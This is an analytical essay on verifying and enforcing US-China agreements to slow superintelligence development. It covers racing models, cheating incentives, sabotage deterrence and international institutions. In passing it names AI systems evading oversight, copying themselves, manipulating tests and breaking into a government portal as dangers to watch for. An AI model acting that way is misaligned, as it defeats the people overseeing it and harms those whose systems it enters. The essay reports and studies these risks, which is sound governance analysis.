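Baker and colleagues think that independent layers of monitoring could eventually cover one another's weaknesses while keeping models and data confidential. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect cheats to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Finding out how much progress is enough requires building the devices and paying skilled people to try to defeat them. Companies could let researchers test taps and power sensors in a few working data centres now, before any government has to rely on them.

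## Why rivals might keep or break an agreement

Before breaking an AI agreement, a government would weigh what it could gain against what it could lose if inspectors caught it. It would also consider what its rivals were likely to do, because a country that keeps its promises while others cheat could lose the race to build superintelligence. People who disagree about whether the United States and China could slow down together often disagree about the size of these gains and losses.

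### How racing makes AI more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

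Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is therefore

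1 − µ/(e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so cutting corners gains a team little. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to that case.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
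| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to catch up. At lower enmity, though, making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its capability lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up could draw level by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which would be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. It therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that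 is 0.1 ahead takes a tenth of the possible precautions and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

Extra teams can make the race safer. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

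Frontier developers have a fair idea of who is ahead because they publish test scores, and inspectors would give them a better one. If an agreement between bitter rivals then collapsed and the race resumed, that knowledge might be dangerous. But too much secrecy would make an agreement hard to reach.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first project decides everything, that safety always slows a project down, and that nobody learns from smaller accidents. The model still explains why teams that all fear a disaster might take large risks.

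The model also shows why rivals might want an agreement and then break it. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding in the race. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50 per cent chance. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82 would raise its own chance to 54 per cent and reduce its honest rival's to 33 per cent, leaving about a 12 per cent chance of disaster.

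### When cheating pays

Let C be the value to a government of keeping an agreement, G what it would gain by cheating undetected, and L what it would lose if caught. If p is the chance that others catch it in time, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when C is no smaller than this, which means

p ≥ (G − C)/(G + L)

With invented values of G = 100, C = 20 and L = 60, inspectors need an 80/160, or 50 per cent, chance of catching a cheat. If the government thinks undetected cheating would gain it 1,000 instead of 100, the required chance rises to 980/1,060, or about 92 per cent. A harsher punishment could make up for weaker inspections, but L would have to rise from 60 to 960 to bring the required chance back to 50 per cent.

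Detection counts only if it comes early enough for others to respond. The breakout time, the time a party needs to reach a forbidden capability once it stops complying, therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Inspectors with a 50 per cent chance of finding a secret project each year would catch half of the projects that took one year and about 94 per cent of those that took four. The higher rate would be enough to deter a government even when G is 1,000.

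C depends on what the other side does. If a government expects its rival to cheat and win, the value of keeping the agreement may be negative. Once C falls below −L, the formula gives a required chance above 100 per cent, so no inspection of that government could persuade it to comply. It would first have to believe that its rival was complying too. Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks an agreement can work without trust if cheating is detectable and has serious enough consequences.

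### Decisive advantage and shared catastrophe

Under the formula, an agreement looks hardest to people who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others. Trump expressed this belief simply when he said "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The belief makes G enormous. It also lowers C, because a government that restrained itself while its rival cheated could lose everything.

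Both countries can also believe they might win. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in a discussion reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. A country that expected to lose the race would have more reason to accept a halt, because it would be giving up less.

By contrast, believing that superintelligence could kill everyone reduces the expected gain from cheating, because success may be worthless to the winner. Suppose success is worth 1,000, and an undetected project has a probability q of causing a disaster that harms its own government by D. The gain from cheating is G = (1 − q) × 1,000 − q × D. The table shows how good detection would have to be, with C = 20 and L = 60 as before.

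| Chance that the project ends in disaster | Detection needed if D = 1,000 | Detection needed if D = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 92% | 84% |
| 10% | 91% | none |
| 25% | 86% | none |
| 40% | 69% | none |
| 50% | none | none |

If a disaster is only as bad as success is good, a government has to think disaster very likely before it will comply without inspections. If extinction is ten times worse than victory is good, a risk of about 9 per cent is enough to make it comply. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why leaders could respond differently to a warning that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each government would also have to accept that the warning applied to its own project. One that thinks its scientists are careful and its rival's are reckless would see the risk of catastrophe as another reason to build superintelligence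 first.

Wagman proposes basing an agreement on the dangers both countries share. She doubts they will soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military use, but says neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help build biological weapons. She suggests they choose warning signs in advance, such as rapid growth in automated AI research, increasingly skilful manipulation of tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified work.

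An agreement like Wagman's would require less at first than a halt would, so cautious governments might accept it sooner. But its promises become hard to keep just when superintelligence looks closest and cheating is most tempting. Scher and colleagues would halt development well before then. Wagman's plan could still be a useful step if governments started monitoring the warning signs now, before they disagreed about what the signs meant.

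### Whether one country can slow down alone

If no agreement is possible, the United States could slow down on its own. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a unilateral American pause. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in December 2026 that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people expect, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American work.

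It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers. Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates gives an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly.

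The larger figure builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals, counting what those rivals rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have improved with compute in the past, this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The estimate relies on a few experiments, including some by DeepSeek, so it could be well off. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and by copying techniques that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that followers gain more than distillation alone gives them.

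A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the United States develops AI at a fraction v of its normal speed, while China, which is m months behind, continues at full speed. China catches up after

m/(1 − v) months

If the United States slows to half speed, a 7-month lead lasts 14 months and a 14-month lead lasts 28. If it stops completely, the leads last 7 and 14 months.

The longer catch-up estimates assume that China can no longer learn from American models. In a complete pause, Chinese companies could keep studying the American models already on sale, so they would probably catch up with those quickly. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is therefore a reasonable guess for a complete pause. ChinaTalk's argument works better for a partial slowdown, in which Chinese companies would also have less new American work to copy.

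It works better still if American companies keep developing models but release them later. If following American models saves China six months, withholding new models for an extra six months would remove roughly the same amount of time that the delay gives China to catch up, so the gap between public models might hardly change. But development inside the American companies would continue at full speed, so the delay would do little about the danger of models used internally to build their successors.

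American companies are also trying to make distillation harder without slowing their own AI development. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around this. Distillation is harder to stop in programming, because customers can see the code a model writes and the tools it uses. Models that are better at programming can help automate AI research, so China may be closest to the United States in the field that matters most for building superintelligence.

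The United States could probably slow down a little on its own, but it cannot prevent superintelligence that way. Estimates of how many months it could spare are also less useful if automated research makes AI progress much faster. Even an agreement with China might only postpone the problem. Scher and colleagues think developers elsewhere would catch up, probably in a couple of years, unless the agreement applied worldwide.

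### Sanctions, chips and prior promises

Under Scher and colleagues' plan, countries that joined the agreement would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which raises C. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project.

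Sanctions might work against a small country that relies on trade with the United States and China. They seem less likely to work against either of those two, because the American and Chinese economies are large enough to survive most sanctions and each country could retaliate. A government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept years of lost trade to develop it.

Denying a country chips lengthens the breakout time instead of punishing a cheat afterwards. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled both existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires, which would give others plenty of time to notice. But their plan keeps the chips in use, so it gives less warning.

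The United States could also reward compliance by selling China advanced chips. Amodei wants cooperation with China on pacing and continued limits on its access to these chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation would look like from Beijing's side while the United States restricted China's computing power. If China gets no advanced chips whether it complies or not, withholding them cannot deter it from cheating. Selling chips as long as China complied would give the United States something to take away, but China could use the chips for a secret project in the meantime. This leverage would also shrink as China made more chips of its own.

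Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a superintelligence could itself help enforce an AI agreement. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks the agreement should lose more than they gained by it. If the superintelligence shared broadly accepted human values and learned that its makers had cheated, it might withhold rewards from them or punish them. A government planning to cheat would have to worry about this even if no inspector ever found its project.

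In the example where undetected cheating gains 1,000, a 50 per cent chance that the system withheld the whole prize would reduce G to 500 and lower the required chance of detection from 92 to 86 per cent. Lowering it to 50 per cent would take a 90 per cent chance of refusal. A cheating government would also try hard to build a system that obeyed it, and could filter the agreement out of its training data. Manheim replies that even its makers would not want a system that disregarded prior commitments, because they could not trust it. That might make a careful leader hesitate, but a leader willing to cheat has probably already decided that the system will obey. Manheim expects the agreement to shift incentives at least marginally, though he does not claim it would be enough to ensure safety, and a public promise would have very little downside.

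### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

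Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers can already more or less deter each other by threatening to sabotage large AI projects, because these projects are easy to damage. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by explaining how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend that governments keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

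A government has little to gain from starting a superintelligence project that it expects its rivals to destroy. Those rivals do not need its permission to watch or attack the project, which gives the threat of sabotage an advantage over inspections, particularly if the United States and China never sign an agreement.

A nuclear attack is obvious, and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but a state that waited until its rival had superintelligence might be unable to respond. It would have to attack earlier, on incomplete evidence. Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to this kind of deterrence, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that a rival's progress is hard to see. Spies may miss an advance in algorithms that needs no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Missing a dangerous project would make the threat of attack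 useless, and attacking a harmless one could start a war.

If rivals had only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a project in time, the formula would require L to be about 2,270 when G is 1,000. Bombing another nuclear power might cause a loss that large, but the attacker would risk one too, so the threatened country may doubt that anyone would do it. Threats of lesser sabotage are more credible, but the sabotage would do less damage. A cyberattack might delay a training run by weeks, and even destroying a data centre would leave copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge elsewhere.

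Nobody has publicly defined a point at which sabotage would begin. Without one, each side would decide for itself which research was too dangerous, and might move closer to superintelligence to see whether the other reacted. Scher and colleagues also allow members to disrupt a dangerous project, but only after an agreement has defined violations and given everyone a way to show they are complying. Sabotage could help enforce such an agreement as a last resort, but it is a poor substitute for one, because the same fear that deters a government from starting a project could lead its rivals to attack by mistake.

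### What Washington and Beijing have done

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

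The channel could help most when one country cannot tell an accident from an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think Washington had sent them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A break-in by a company's agents is plausible, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government health data portal.

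Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's narrower definition would produce fewer calls but could miss early signs of trouble. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents to them.

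A working channel could make a later agreement easier to keep, because an honest government has less reason to comply if its rival might punish it for an accident. If the chance of a false accusation is f, the chance of detection needed for compliance rises to (G − C + f × (C + L))/(G + L). With the original values of G = 100, C = 20 and L = 60, a 10 per cent chance of false accusation raises the required chance of detection from 50 to 55 per cent. But the channel would do little to reveal a hidden project, because a government that was cheating would not report it.

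Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Officials set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Because it is still part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

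Neither government has agreed to slow down. VOA reported that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Guardrails covering testing and accidents might be compatible with that position, but a limit on progress would be hard to reconcile with it.

Beijing has been less direct about the pace of development. When reporters asked about Amodei's call for pacing and continued chip restrictions, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both objected to China being contained, but neither said whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to American companies. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental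 dialogue* (2026), Guo says China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to Washington.

Experts expect modest results. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump had more freedom to hold talks because he was confident in the American lead. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin discussing how each country saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. If those talks persuaded both governments that superintelligence threatened whichever country built it, they could make cheating less tempting even before anyone had agreed on inspections.

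## What kind of international body could hold authority

An incident channel only lets officials talk. A limit on training runs would also need people to send inspectors, lower the limit as algorithms improve, and decide whether a country has cheated. When OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded because AI posed too many kinds of problem and involved too many kinds of actor. That is a good reason not to put one agency in charge of chatbots, copyright and autonomous weapons, but a weaker objection to an agency that would only stop or supervise superintelligence, which a small number of companies are trying to build.

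Most proposals follow one of four designs, and the table compares an example of each. Intelsat built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering.

| | Inspectorate (IAEA) | Council of two (the draft agreement) | Joint project (Intelsat from 1973) | Standards body (FATF) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | about 180 states | any state that joins | states that invest | 40 members |
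| Who votes | a board of 35 states, usually by majority | the United States and China, by consensus | investors, by share, up to 40% each | all members, by consensus |
| What it may order | inspections that a state has agreed to accept | limits on training, chips and research | its own staff and equipment | nothing, but it can blacklist a country |
| Who pays | all members | the council's members | investors | members |
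| How fast it can act | years in hard cases | days, if both powers agree | about as fast as a company | weeks for a new rule, years to judge a country |
| If a great power refuses | it can veto penalties in the Security Council | deadlock or force | it can build its own | other countries can limit trade with it |

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

Governments first tried to put atomic energy under international authority in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. American advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. Fuel for power stations and bombs comes from the same mines and factories, so an inspector would have to guess what each government intended. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant,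 so any government caught running such a plant would be in breach, whatever its reasons.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added that the authority must punish violators, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

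In July the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the plan. Some blame Baruch's attack on the veto, or an American offer under which the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its research while the United States kept its bombs. Others, including David Holloway in his history of the Soviet bomb, think Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have built one in any case.

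If the terms were at fault, an AI agreement should require both sides to make matching concessions at the same time, rather than let the leader keep its advantage until its rival has complied. If Holloway is right, even fair terms will fail until both governments fear the technology more than they fear being without it.

The plan also showed how quickly alarm can change what governments will consider. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had formally offered to hand its most powerful technology to an international authority. Proposals for international control of technology predate the bomb, and Waqar Zaidi's history of them, one of three books reviewed in *Silicon Sovereigns*, starts in 1920 and covers aviation as well as atomic energy.

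### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, had a much smaller job than Baruch's authority. It owned no mines or bomb factories, but promoted peaceful nuclear technology and inspected the projects that governments agreed to open to it. In *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, Lee finds this history hopeful because the superpowers began to cooperate once they saw that nuclear weapons could destroy both of them. But by 1957 both already had hydrogen bombs. If a superintelligence could escape control the first time anyone built one, governments would have to cooperate before they had comparable proof of the danger.

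The inspections became broader in two steps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), it rests on a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. These countries must also accept inspection of all their nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors look for material a country has not declared. Scher and colleagues count 144 states that allowed such visits by June 2025.

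An inspection starts with a declaration. The government lists its nuclear material and reports every transfer, and inspectors check whether the books balance:

missing material = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and run cameras between visits. If they cannot explain a discrepancy, they ask the government about it and can request a special inspection. The agency's board, which represents 35 states, can then declare the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

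This process can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA was designed without the power to compel a state. An AI inspectorate would have to act much faster, since a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run within weeks.

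Inspectors could track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, but they could not track models this way. Stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that their supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive items on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. An IAEA for AI could therefore supervise the training of new models fairly well, but it could do little about a dangerous model that had already spread.

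Belfield would build the agency gradually from the national institutes that already test frontier models. It would agree on safeguards at AI summits, check whether countries applied them, and only later inspect data centres. A separate chip agreement would give countries a reason to take part, because only those with approved AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The NPT similarly uses access to nuclear technology as an incentive.

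The offer appeals to countries without a chip industry, but it does little to persuade the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China if it can make its own. Belfield also acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training across many sites, removed the need for huge data centres.

Another difficulty in borrowing from the NPT is that it recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and does not require them to put their weapons programmes under inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to start with these two countries, which have the least experience of opening their most sensitive sites to an international agency. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side sent its own inspectors to the other, are better precedents for inspecting a superpower. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*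 (2025) reviews the literature and finds that most analyses stress the limits of an IAEA for AI, and that several authors would instead combine features of different institutions.

### A council run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues build their agreement around the United States and China, because it could not work without them. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit others. The council would appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once, to run a technical body that tracks chips, supervises training and decides which research to restrict. Council members would pay for the regular budget. The council's decisions would have to be unanimous, and either country could veto a decision by the technical body.

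The two governments would also supervise AI development directly. Before anyone in a member country could start a training run large enough to need approval, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree in writing. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

This structure could act quickly. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the limit on training, the number of chips people may keep unmonitored, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation.

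But it can act quickly only while Washington and Beijing agree. If they disagree, the existing rules stay in force. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. I agree, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. Since better algorithms make a fixed limit on training less effective, a government that wanted more capable AI would only have to block every change.

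The council would be weakest when one of its own members cheated, because it would need that member's agreement to declare a violation, order extra monitoring or call for sanctions. The draft therefore lets any member take "protective actions" on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to the military destruction of AI hardware. They are supposed to be proportionate, publicly explained and a last resort, and other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, but a member that had attacked without good reason could block a finding against itself. The council could therefore govern other countries, but its two founders would still depend on the threat of sabotage to hold each other to the agreement.

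A different voting rule would help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on this procedure but require the whole council to approve each one. They could return to the convention's approach, even with only two members, by letting an inspection proceed unless both voted against it. Neither country could then block an inspection alone, though a government might still refuse to let inspectors in. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well even the stronger rule would work in a crisis.

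A member could also leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A small country might comply, but the United States or China could refuse, as North Korea ignored the consequences of leaving the NPT. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as kill switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, chips that stop working without regular approval from several governments, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. A country that left would then lose much more, but these measures would also let each government damage the other's economy in a dispute unrelated to AI.

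Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose copying this arrangement, which seems sensible, though China would have to tolerate it in an agreement that China helped to run.

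Many Americans would object to giving Beijing a veto over American research. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece in The Dossier about the open letter on pacing, predicts that China would ignore any agreement and that inspectors could never verify compliance. The second claim is too strong, because many checks on chips and large data centres already look feasible. The piece is more convincing when it questions who would staff an international committee. Most people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and experts who oppose a slowdown might not want to join.

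### A joint project

Governments could also merge their projects instead of monitoring each other's. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that an international monopoly on dangerous AI would need less invasive monitoring than an agreement between rivals. As in 1946, the reasoning is that if only one organisation may carry out large training runs, inspectors who find one anywhere else don't have to work out what it is for. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than inspections or limiting who gets the technology, and they warn that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty.

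The best argument for a joint project is that it would end the race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take risks only because a rival might win. A single team has no rival, so it can take every precaution the model allows. It might still fail because nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, but it could stop to find out without losing. Countries that shared the cost could also share the resulting medicines and other benefits, which would give them less reason to start their own projects.

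People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council and pays according to its national income. The laboratory shows that governments can run expensive research together for decades. But its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and publishing a method for building superintelligence would make it available to everyone. CERN costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, whereas Belfield expects frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment by 2030. Members would want much more control over a project of that size and over what it produced.

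Intelsat is closer to what a leading country might accept. The United States led the world in satellite technology when it set up the communications satellite consortium with a group of mostly Western countries in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, the American partner, began with 61 per cent of the votes and managed the system. The United States gave up some control in exchange for money, customers and a single worldwide network. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it had invested. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

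A second superintelligence project could restart the race, whereas a second satellite network did no great harm. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks the partnership would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by single companies or countries, and less likely to provoke rivals than an American national project.

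Merging the American companies would probably still look hostile to Beijing. In the racing model, five teams with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time when nobody knows any team's capability. If they merged into two blocs that each considered the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the risk would still be 50 per cent. If everyone knew every team's capability, the risk would be 67 per cent in both cases. The merger would therefore make the world much safer only if it didn't make the contest with China more bitter.

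A project that included China would avoid this problem but create others. If the project misunderstood how its system worked, there might be no independent team to notice. A thief who broke into its data centre would get the most capable model in existence. Whoever controlled the project would control superintelligence. Members could limit this power with voting caps, or by requiring keys held by several countries to run the model, but a government hosting the data centres could surround them with soldiers and ignore the votes.

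*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that the UN is badly placed to run such a project, because a few countries and companies have most of the expertise. It suggests leaving the work to a group of advanced countries, or to companies and research institutes with government funding. That may be more efficient, but it gives everyone else less reason to trust the result.

A joint project may make more sense after a halt than as a way of avoiding one. Scher and colleagues mention a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. By then governments would have counted the chips and tested the inspections, so members would have some way to check that nobody was secretly building a second system.

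### A standards body without a treaty

All these bodies would probably need a treaty or something close to one, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to negotiate one. Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, suggested a quicker route in Foreign Affairs in December 2026. He proposes a new organisation that would write safety standards for AI, judge whether countries enforce them, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that do. He thinks governments could set it up within months.

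His main example is the FATF, which the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, but doesn't inspect banks itself. It places countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist, and its members must apply extra checks to transactions involving blacklisted countries.

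No treaty obliges a listed country to obey the FATF, but other countries' banks make disobedience expensive. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business with blacklisted countries. Grey-listed countries also face higher costs and lose investment, so their governments change their laws. Trager reports that the FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and that around 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

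Standards can also spread with less pressure. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators, published 12 recommended practices for banks that use AI. None is binding, but Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that they will influence how regulators supervise banks. Once a regulator checks banks against a recommendation, a bank that ignores it will have to explain why.

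Aviation is a less exact precedent, since the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rests on a treaty, signed in Chicago in 1944. But its technical standards get much of their force from control over access to other countries. A government can declare that it will not follow a standard, but other governments can then keep its aircraft out. The United States does not let airlines start new American routes if their home regulator fails to meet ICAO standards. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation suits AI better than nuclear weapons do, because both are part of ordinary commerce, whereas governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start. Fortune (2026) published a similar argument for copying finance, on the grounds that private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world.

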